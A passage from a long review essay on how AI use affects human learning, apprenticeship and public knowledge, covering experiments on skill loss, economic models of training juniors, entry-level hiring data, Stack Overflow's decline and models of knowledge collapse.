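| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Twelve people used the AI in ways that involved some effort to understand, and their scores average about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve average about 33%, so this half of the AI users accounts for nearly the whole difference between the two groups in the experiment. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the participants chose their own way of working, and those who were more curious or more able may have asked more questions. Researchers would have to assign people at random to different ways of using AI to find out.

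The loss in the experiment could be larger or smaller than it would be at work. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn, even though they knew a quiz was coming. But they also had to write their questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer agents, which can do a task with hardly any input. Many participants had seven or more years of programming experience, and they too scored lower with AI, so never-skilling can also affect experienced programmers.

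It was also hard to measure how well people work without AI. In a pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

### Fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with 1,222 people in the United States and analysed data from 1,058 of them. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

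In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had not used it. This comparison was unfair to the AI group because the researchers had dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and someone with AI could solve three without being able to do fractions. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and in their second experiment they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap was smaller this time, with the AI group solving 71% and the other group 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

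Most of the AI users in the second experiment (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers. In both studies, though, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have differed from the others to begin with. People who had an AI assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had one. Not using the assistant is very unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though their scores on the three easy screening problems were not significantly different.

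The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. People who had used AI for the first five questions solved 76% of the final three and skipped 8%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 89% and skipped 1%. This result helps to separate the effect of practice from that of effort. In the fractions experiments, the people without AI had just done eleven or twelve problems themselves and seen corrections, so they may have done better because they had practised. Five passages are unlikely to make anyone a much better reader, so a drop in effort among the AI users is a more plausible explanation here. Skipping alone could account for about half of the gap.

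Liu and colleagues think that getting instant answers changes how long people expect a task to take, so working unaided begins to feel slow. Participants may instead have resented losing the assistant mid-task. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and someone taking a real exam might recover quickly from either feeling. The experiments are good evidence that people who have just been getting answers from AI do worse for the next few minutes, but not that anyone became permanently less able to read or do fractions.

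### AI tutors

If asking AI for answers causes the harm, a system that guides students without giving away the solution should cause less of it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which Hamsa Bastani and her co-authors gave high-school students GPT-4 to practise mathematics with. The students later did worse without it, but a version built to guide them partly prevented the harm.

The most encouraging result so far comes from a randomised trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Teachers were meant to use the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini model in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, up to a total of 12 hours. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. That average includes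 the 31% of students who never used the tutor. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. This sounds more dramatic than the score gain because it assumes that students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

Students elsewhere may gain less, though this is a guess. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into lessons, whereas a student working alone may use one instead of reading or working through problems. Students whose teachers have little time for individual help also stand to gain more from a tutor than students who can easily get such help. And Google was evaluating its own product. Even so, a randomised trial with 1,763 students is substantial evidence that AI can help people learn, and the general claim that it prevents learning can no longer be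 defended.

### Years of use, relearning and groups

Almost all the learning experiments ended within hours or weeks. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the programming tasks, and the April experiments lasted about 15 minutes each. The three-year Japanese study is a rare exception, but it covers a single visual task. Records of everyday AI use can cover far more people over longer periods, but they do not measure what those people have learned.

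*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study, compares how successive cohorts practise an elite skill. Newer cohorts practise in a style that resembles working with AI. Established users did not change their habits, so the difference comes from who joined. The researchers say they have not shown that AI caused it, and something else about the newcomers could explain it.

It is also unclear how easily people can learn or relearn a skill after relying on AI. Shen and Tamkin did not test what would happen if the programmers who had delegated everything came back a week later and worked with Trio alone for half an hour. They might catch up quickly, because they had at least seen working code, or they might have to begin again. Their low quiz scores would be a serious problem only if they had to begin again. The Finnish accountants did relearn their manual procedures on the job, but no one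 can say how much skill they recovered without a measure of what they had before. Trials of regular practice without AI would also need to measure earlier skill.

None of these researchers tested how well a group can do something together. Participants in the experiments worked alone at a screen, whereas programmers at a company can ask a colleague. If half of a team uses AI in ways that preserve understanding, as half of Shen and Tamkin's AI users seem to have done, someone may still be able to repair the code when the AI fails, provided the others know whom to ask and that person has time. If the whole team is working to a deadline, everyone may delegate the same parts to AI, leaving no one who understands them. Average scores can't be used to tell these teams apart.

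The strongest test of collective competence would randomly assign whole departments to work with or without AI and follow them for several years. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work for a period with AI and a period without it. These would be much better than a before-and-after comparison, but they would still measure doctors individually. They would also include only people who already have jobs, so they could not detect a loss caused by hospitals or companies hiring fewer beginners.

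## What happens when novices no longer learn from experts?

A profession outlives its members because they train their successors, and much of that training happens during ordinary work. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described the process in *Situated Learning* (1991). Newcomers begin with minor but real tasks, working close enough to experts to watch them. They take on harder tasks as they improve, and eventually teach newcomers themselves. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation, because beginners work at the edge of the activity and everyone accepts that they belong there. They called the group that shares the work a community of practice. Among the Liberian tailors whom Lave studied, apprentices started with buttons and hems. They knew what a finished garment looked like before anyone let them cut cloth, a step at which mistakes are expensive.

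Beginners get this access partly because experts need their help. In open surgery the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee is busy throughout the operation and can take over more of it as she improves. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments from a console. Matt Beane observed and interviewed surgeons at American teaching hospitals for *Shadow Learning* (2019) and found that most trainees in robotic surgery got little chance to operate. Although the robot could not operate by itself, it made the helper unnecessary, which was enough to take away most trainees' practice. A minority became competent anyway by specialising early at the expense of their general training, spending long hours with simulators and recorded operations, and seeking out cases where nobody supervised them closely. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent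 Technology* argues that newer technology is disrupting apprenticeship in many other professions, though he thinks there is still time to preserve it.

### How junior work pays for training

Someone has to pay for the time experts spend teaching novices, and the economist Gary Becker observed that firms have little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains that firms get round this by having juniors earn money for them while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, gives other examples, such as medical residents who draw blood and kitchen trainees who chop vegetables for months or years.

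Suppose the law firm gives contract review to an AI system. Clients will no longer pay $500 an hour for a junior to do it, so the firm loses the income that covered the partners' teaching. The junior no longer reads hundreds of contracts, and partners can no longer tell from her drafts what she has misunderstood. The firm could give her practice contracts to review instead, but no client would pay for that work, and she could still take what she learned to a rival.

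Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, worked out how such a bargain would run before AI entered into it. In their model, a novice has no money, cannot borrow, and may leave at any time with whatever she has learned. The expert can teach as fast as he likes, but he wants to be paid. He therefore teaches her something for free, keeps what she produces, teaches her a little more, and so on. If he teaches too much at the start, she soon has no reason to stay. If he teaches too little, she produces nothing worth keeping. His most profitable plan is to bring her straight away to 1/e of a fully trained person's output, or about 37% (e is the mathematical constant 2.718...). After that, her output grows at the rate of interest, r, until she knows everything:

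output in year t = (1/e) × (1 + r)^(t − 1) × full output

Garicano and Rayo (2017) later called this the 1/e rule. Under it, training takes longer than necessary because the expert gains by prolonging it. At an interest rate of 5%, the novice would need about twenty years to reach full output. Few apprenticeships last that long, so either novices are much less patient than a 5% rate implies, or something outside the model, such as competition between employers, speeds up their training.

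Garicano and Rayo then added AI to the model in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). AI raises the floor, meaning the level a junior must reach before she is more useful than the AI alone. It may also raise the ceiling, meaning what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. If the ceiling is more than e (about 2.72) times the floor, training is at least as profitable for the senior as before AI. Below that ratio, the senior has less knowledge to sell, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI may make it not worth offering.

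An example with invented numbers, using the 2013 formulas, shows how this can happen. Suppose a junior values a dollar received a year from now at 78 cents today, and training her costs the firm as much as a trained lawyer produced in a year before AI.

| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Ceiling ÷ floor | Years the junior works to pay for training | Present value of that work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
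| Before AI | none | 1 | – | 4 | 1.48 |
| AI does half of what a trained lawyer does | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.22 |
| AI does 70% | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| AI does 70%, but doubles a trained lawyer's output | 0.7 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 2.96 |

In the second row, the ratio has fallen below e, and training is still profitable, but less so. In the third row, training costs more than it brings in, so the firm stops offering it. The example also favors training, because it credits the junior with everything she produces. A firm that could run the AI without her would count only what she adds, and would stop training sooner.

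The outcome therefore depends on whether the floor or the ceiling rises faster, which may differ between professions. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that universities could help by bringing students above the floor before they start work. That would move the cost of early training from firms to students and taxpayers.

### When fewer novices learn from the best

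Expertise may also decline even when every novice has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people work for one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices want to work for the best experts, but each expert has room for only a few. Because novices have no savings and cannot borrow, they can compete for a place only by accepting lower wages, if necessary working for nothing.

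An expert's project contains N units of routine work. Machines do I of these, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. Skill grows from one period to the next because the best experts each train more than one successor, while the least skilled cannot hire profitably and train nobody. In the long run, output is multiplied each period by

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

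Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7 and I = 1, so each expert hires 1.7 novices. If there are 100 novices, the best 59 experts train all of them. If machines then take over another half unit of work, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and the 100 novices are spread across the best 83 experts. Nobody is unemployed, but about 29 of the novices now learn from people who were not previously good enough to have trainees.

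Output rises at first, because machines do the work better than novices did and more experts are producing. With Ide's other values (θ = 0.5, and machines twice as productive as novices), the initial rise is 68%. But growth drops from about 30% per period to about 10%, so output relative to an economy without the extra automation is 1.68 × 0.84^t after t periods. The advantage is gone after three periods, and after four, output is 16% lower than it would have been. Skill keeps growing in Ide's model, but more slowly because fewer people learn from the best, whereas in Henrich's model of Tasmania it declines when too few people are learning.

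The best experts automate anyway because others bear part of the cost. A novice who loses her place with a leading expert loses future earnings, and so do the people she would later have trained. She would pay to keep the place, but she has no money and may already be working for almost nothing. Ide shows that automation can lower total welfare if people care enough about the future.

The prediction reverses if AI reduces supervision so much that experts can run more projects and take on more novices overall, or if it creates enough new work for juniors. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits his gloomier case better, but his main model also makes the doubtful assumption that a novice learns just as much from a mentor with many trainees as from one with few. An expert with fewer trainees might teach each of them better, as Ide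 allows in an extension, so his growth rates shouldn't be read as forecasts. His point that counting entry-level jobs can miss a loss of expertise is more useful.

Studies unrelated to AI support the idea that early placements matter. Ide cites research on a large American company where young engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. In another study, economists who finished their training when universities were hiring few people took jobs at lower-ranked institutions and later published less. But so far only anecdotes suggest that AI is sending graduates to weaker employers.

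### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examine records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and rank occupations by how exposed they are to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole.

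The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from young workers leaving or being dismissed more often. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. This fits the account in which juniors work in exchange for training, since employers seem to be cutting the jobs that AI can replace and keeping those where it assists.

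Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead of occupations. The May 2026 version of their paper uses the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. In the 2025 version, junior employment at adopting firms fell sharply relative to other firms from early 2023, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). Ide puts that fall at 9%, with no effect on senior staff. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, notes that promotions of existing staff rose at these firms. Juniors who already had a job may therefore be advancing faster, while fewer new ones are hired.

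Firms that advertise for AI specialists are unlikely to be typical, however. Many may be technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway. Interest rates are another possible cause, because the Federal Reserve began to raise them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely circulated chart in which American share prices rise by more than 70% from November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%. People have read it as a sign that AI is replacing workers, but higher interest rates could also have reduced openings.

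Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In their August paper, they add that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it. This is good evidence against the view that employers were only correcting earlier over-hiring.

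There are other reasons to doubt that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did; they present their findings as descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, so a weak market for graduates in general might explain part of it. But AI may itself be weakening that market by supplying the kind of knowledge that people learn from books, and the adjustment would then hide some of AI's effect. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Remote work may also have made juniors less attractive to hire, since they are harder to teach from a distance, although the gap persists when the researchers control for remote work.

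Some studies find little effect or even the opposite. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Ide cites, finds that chatbots spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings. Earnings may be the wrong measure, though, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American employers have adjusted how many people they employ rather than base pay. A study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis finds gains in employment and wages for younger workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have argued that its data may not be detailed enough to show what is happening to beginners.

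It has probably become harder for young Americans to enter the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible part of the reason. But these studies measure only the number of jobs, and a smaller group of new hires could still learn well. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. They were less willing when the tasks called for judgement than when the tasks were standardised, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. If managers act on these answers, the juniors they hire will get harder work from the start. Some will learn faster that way, but others will miss the easy cases on which they could have made their first mistakes safely, like the small tear that the Southmead coordinator assigned to a new midwife.

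### Can AI pass on experts' methods?

Experts cannot write down all they know, but an AI system may pick up some of it from records of their work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such a system in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). It had learned from earlier customer-support conversations which replies tended to work, and it suggested replies to agents as they typed to customers. The study covered 5,179 agents, who were given the system at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the system resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced gained most, and the best gained little. With the system's help, agents with two months' experience did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

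Garicano lists similar results. In trials with 4,867 software developers, those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. A system that helped taxi drivers find passengers benefited only the less skilled drivers, narrowing the gap with the others by 14%. These figures come from people who still had the tool, so they don't show whether anyone learned from using it.

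The customer-support study does have some evidence on learning. During system outages, agents who had used the system still worked faster than they had before it arrived, and the effect was larger for those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had absorbed some of the better agents' methods, although the outages were short and the comparison mainly measures speed. Support agents also see the same problems repeatedly, so good answers are easier for them to remember than for a doctor who sees a rare disease once a year.

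The design of the tool probably matters as well. The support agents read each suggestion, decided whether to use it and dealt with the customer themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI write all their code did much less of the work and learned little. Garicano similarly distinguishes AI that only advises, which helps novices most, from AI that works on its own, which can displace them. The support system dates from 2020 and 2021, when AI could do little more than advise. Today, a company that wanted to save money might let an AI agent answer the customer directly, leaving no novice to learn from its replies.

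Even a good advisory system needs a source of good methods. This one learned partly from the conversations of the company's best agents, who benefited little from it themselves. When the company changes its products, someone has to solve the new problems before the system can pass on the solutions. AI may increasingly do this itself. Where it can't, the company will still need human experts, and will have to give some beginners the time and the cases they need to become experts.

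## Does public knowledge shrink when people ask AI instead of one another?

The customer-support system learned from one company's conversations. General AI models learned much of their programming from public websites, including Stack Overflow, where programmers have asked and answered one another's questions since 2008. These posts help strangers who later have the same problem, but those strangers can't find a private exchange with a chatbot. Readers can also check a public answer and add, for example, that a fix fails on older versions of a program.

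Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that people contribute too little of this kind of knowledge even without AI. They also discuss a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar of how the shortfall could reinforce itself. Stack Overflow partly avoided the problem because asking in public was often the quickest way to get help, but AI has removed that reason to post.

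### The fall of Stack Overflow

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than if it had kept pace with these sites. The average fall over the six months was 15%.

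This result is a quarter fewer posts, including answers, though people sometimes describe it as a quarter fewer questions. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, and the evidence for that fall was weaker. Answers therefore seem to have fallen faster than questions, which suggests that people who gave help were withdrawing as well as those who wanted it.

The decline since then has been far larger. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

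| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions, so they depend on when someone runs the query. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 25,566 for December 2024, but the difference is small compared with the overall fall.

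Stack Overflow was declining before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to about 2014, and many users blame moderators who closed beginners' questions too readily. From about 2020, developers also began joining friendlier chat groups on Discord and Telegram, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* But the site took more than eight years to lose half of its monthly questions, then lost over 80% of the rest in only two. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the surveys in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). AI probably caused most of the later fall, though programmers may have been quicker to leave a site they already disliked.

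### Which questions disappeared

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic and 53% intermediate. Three years later, only about 7% were basic and more than half were advanced. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions also fell faster for the languages people had asked about most, where AI models had more text to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona's team had seen a similar pattern in the first six months. One would expect this if people were replacing the site with AI.

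Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. Advanced questions did grow as a share of the total, but their number probably fell. The researchers estimate that after three years the total number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. For every 100 questions expected, about 20 arrived, of which perhaps 11 were advanced, compared with about 15 in every 100 before. This calculation is rough because the shares are for Python alone, and because the researchers checked the AI model that sorted the questions only against the 124 out of 324 on which four human judges had all agreed.

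The loss would matter less if most of the missing questions were repeats. A user quoted in Futurism's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* says that someone has already asked about any common problem. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only 3% of posts. They also found that the share of questions with negative scores stayed flat after ChatGPT's release. It should have fallen if the missing questions were mainly bad ones. The later figures also show a decline too large to be explained by the loss of basic questions alone. These were about a third of the total, which fell by much more than a third.

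Still, a new question doesn't always add much. Many of the intermediate questions may have needed only a new combination of facts already on the site, which AI does well. Later readers lose little when these questions disappear. Beginners may lose more, because they could start learning a subject by reading other people's easy questions, and start contributing by answering the ones they understood.

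### Which people left

Studies differ on which contributors cut back most. Del Rio-Chanona's team found that in the first six months, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among newcomers, about 15% among experts (people with more than 100 earlier posts), and a little over 20% among everyone in between. By contrast, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) reports a sharp drop among new users. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

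Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped people by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. Those who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers in the following year. Those who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and, on average, answered more, with answers that looked more like ChatGPT's. But the number of these askers who answered at least one question fell from 7,308 in the year before ChatGPT to 3,413 in the year after. The average rose partly because people who had answered only occasionally stopped altogether. Some of them would have stopped anyway, since the researchers had picked people who were active in the first year.

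Experts can also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examines a sister site for programmers who work with Ethereum, a blockchain system. Users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 but 10.9% in 2022, before the new AI assistants could have had much effect. After that, questions fell by about 90% in three years, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. Longer waits give people another reason to ask AI, so a site may keep shrinking even if AI doesn't improve.

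### Reddit, Wikipedia and open-source software

Posting has held up much better on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people seek information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting, where AI is a poorer substitute. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the others, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts do not seem to have offset a large fall in human-written ones.

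They then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. Activity in different communities often diverged by as much as other studies had attributed to AI. Posts in forums for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about that much each year. This is good reason to doubt the exact size of the early Stack Overflow estimate, which used other websites for comparison, but such divergence can't explain a fall from 109,120 questions a month to 969.

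People may keep using Reddit because they want to hear from a person. In a survey of 217 people by Pang and colleagues, respondents relied on AI for convenience but still turned to online communities when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when trust mattered. But the researchers recruited partly through such communities, so they probably missed many people who had stopped using them.

Wikipedia's losses also appear modest so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Liang Lyu and colleagues, found that views and edits fell more for articles that resembled ChatGPT's output than for articles that did not. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, because editors usually start as readers. But a chatbot takes away less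 of the reason to contribute for an editor who writes about medieval bridges than for a programmer with a broken program, because the editor isn't trying to get an urgent problem solved.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, depends on people who maintain it and share what they know. As of June 2025, *Beyond Code* (2025) reported no known earlier study of how generative AI affects knowledge sharing among open-source developers. The case of Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, suggests one way AI could do harm. Tailwind earned money from paid extras that people discovered while reading its documentation, but AI tools could write Tailwind code for people who never opened the documentation. In January 2026 Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people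 than ever were using the toolkit. He had laid off three-quarters of Tailwind's engineers. Several companies then offered sponsorship, and AI can do some maintenance itself, so it would be a mistake to generalise from this one project.

### Has the knowledge moved elsewhere?

Stack Overflow's head of community argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its disappearance, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The site's answers help train AI models, so a programmer who asks an assistant may get something a person once posted. That is a fair defence of the site's existing answers, but it leaves open where answers to new problems will come from.

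Some of the questions may have moved to other public places. KIberblick notes that many open-source projects take questions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or in their own forums. Strangers can read the answers, so the public loses little when a question moves there. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* reports that 20,000 organisations use Stack Overflow's internal product for company knowledge bases, but outsiders can't read those. KIberblick suspects, without giving figures, that even companies are keeping less knowledge, because five colleagues may each ask an AI agent the same question and get five slightly different answers.

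Private chats can also become training data. If an AI company trains on them, a solution found by one user may later reach millions, so in that sense the knowledge survives. But the company controls access to it, and its rivals can't use it, as del Rio-Chanona's team warned. Readers also lose the date of the solution, the name of whoever found it and the objections of people for whom it failed.

AI may also make some public answers unnecessary. An agent that can read a program's source code, run it and test a fix can often solve a problem even if no one has posted about it. The main drawback is then that the same problem gets solved many times. Agents do less well when the solution depends on a fact that is not in the code or the documentation, for instance that one manufacturer's sensors give false readings in damp weather.

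Kallel and El Louadi argue that no single website's figures can show whether public knowledge has shrunk or people are sharing it elsewhere. A better study would start with problems instead of websites. Researchers could list several hundred faults that software updates introduced in 2021, and a similar set from 2026, and check whether a stranger could find a public, working solution to each fault a year after it appeared. If the share of faults with such solutions had stayed the same, people would have been posting elsewhere. If it had fallen, the researchers could give the faults without public solutions to current AI models. The serious cases would be those the models could not solve, since the others would represent little practical loss. To find out how many of the serious cases had been solved privately, researchers would need AI companies and employers to search their own records.

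Making solutions public again might not be difficult. Stack Overflow has begun testing a service where AI agents share solutions and verify one another's. If agents routinely post what they learn, the public record could grow without people having to write it up, provided the agents' owners allow it and the checks are good.

### When everyone gets similar answers

A question on a public forum can attract several competing answers, while a few AI models now answer a large share of questions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Judges rated the stories by people who could get up to five ideas about 8% more novel than the unaided ones. But stories by people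 who could get one idea were about 11% more similar to one another than the unaided stories were, so readers of the whole collection got less variety.

All the ideas came from one model, so the effect may be smaller when people use different models or ask for different things. Training matters too, since Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model tuned on human feedback, but not with an untuned one.

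Less variety can harm a group even when every member does better. Suppose five laboratories are looking for a treatment in different ways, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five instead follow the same plan on an AI's advice, and that plan has a 30% chance of working, each laboratory is more likely to succeed. But if the plan fails for one, it fails for all, so the chance that any of them finds a treatment drops to 30%.

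Variety also matters in Henrich's model of skill in Tasmania, where β stands for how much learners' attempts differ and α for how hard the skill is to copy. With 1,000 learners and a hard skill (α = 7), average skill rises by about 0.48 per generation when β is 1. If β falls to 0.9, average skill declines by about 0.26 per generation, because the luckiest learners no longer improve enough on the expert to make up for what the others lose. AI might also help people copy experts more accurately, which would reduce α. A fall from 7 to 6.7 would stop the decline. No one has measured how AI changes α or β in a real profession.

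Sameness helps in some work. Programmers, for example, have fewer bugs to fix when everyone stores dates in the same format. Variety is more valuable in research, where nobody yet knows which approach will work.

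## Could a whole society become stuck in dependence on AI?

A shortage of public knowledge might correct itself by giving people more reason to work things out and share what they find. But it could also make itself worse, because people who know less may gain less from trying to learn. In 2026 several groups of researchers built mathematical models of how this could happen. They did not fit the models to data, so their conclusions depend on whether their assumptions are right.

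### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present the best-known of these models in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't know what causes them can't choose a treatment.

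People who work on a case learn about that case and also add a little to general knowledge. They benefit mainly from what they learn about the case, so they ignore their contribution to general knowledge, a learning externality, when they decide how hard to work.

AI gives advice only about a person's own case. The better the advice, the less people gain from finding things out for themselves, so they make less effort. This is sensible for each person, and their decisions improve at first. But their effort also used to produce general knowledge, and the next generation inherits less of it. With less general knowledge, studying one's own case is less useful, so people make even less effort.

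Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors about some general fact. A stock of 4, for example, means a typical error of half a unit. The stock in the next period, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

E is the community's total effort, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Suppose X is 5, λE is 5 and Σ² is 0.1. Then 1/X′ = 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so X′ is 5 again, and people are learning just fast enough to keep up with the world. If they halve their effort, X′ falls to about 4.3.

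### When a decline becomes a trap

Whether knowledge can recover from a very low level depends on how much effort is needed to maintain it and how much effort people choose to make.

Setting X′ equal to X in the equation gives the effort needed for upkeep:

λE = Σ²X²/(1 − Σ²X)

When X is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1, so upkeep takes effort of order X². This is very little, because people who know almost nothing have little knowledge that can become obsolete as the world changes.

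The effort that people choose depends on its cost. In the model, an effort of e costs e^α/α, where α is greater than 1 (and unrelated to Henrich's α). A little more effort therefore costs e^(α − 1) per unit. People increase their effort until this equals the benefit of a little more, which is proportional to their chance of getting the general part of the decision right. Near zero, that chance is proportional to √X. So e^(α − 1) is proportional to √X, and e is of order

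X^(1/(2(α − 1)))

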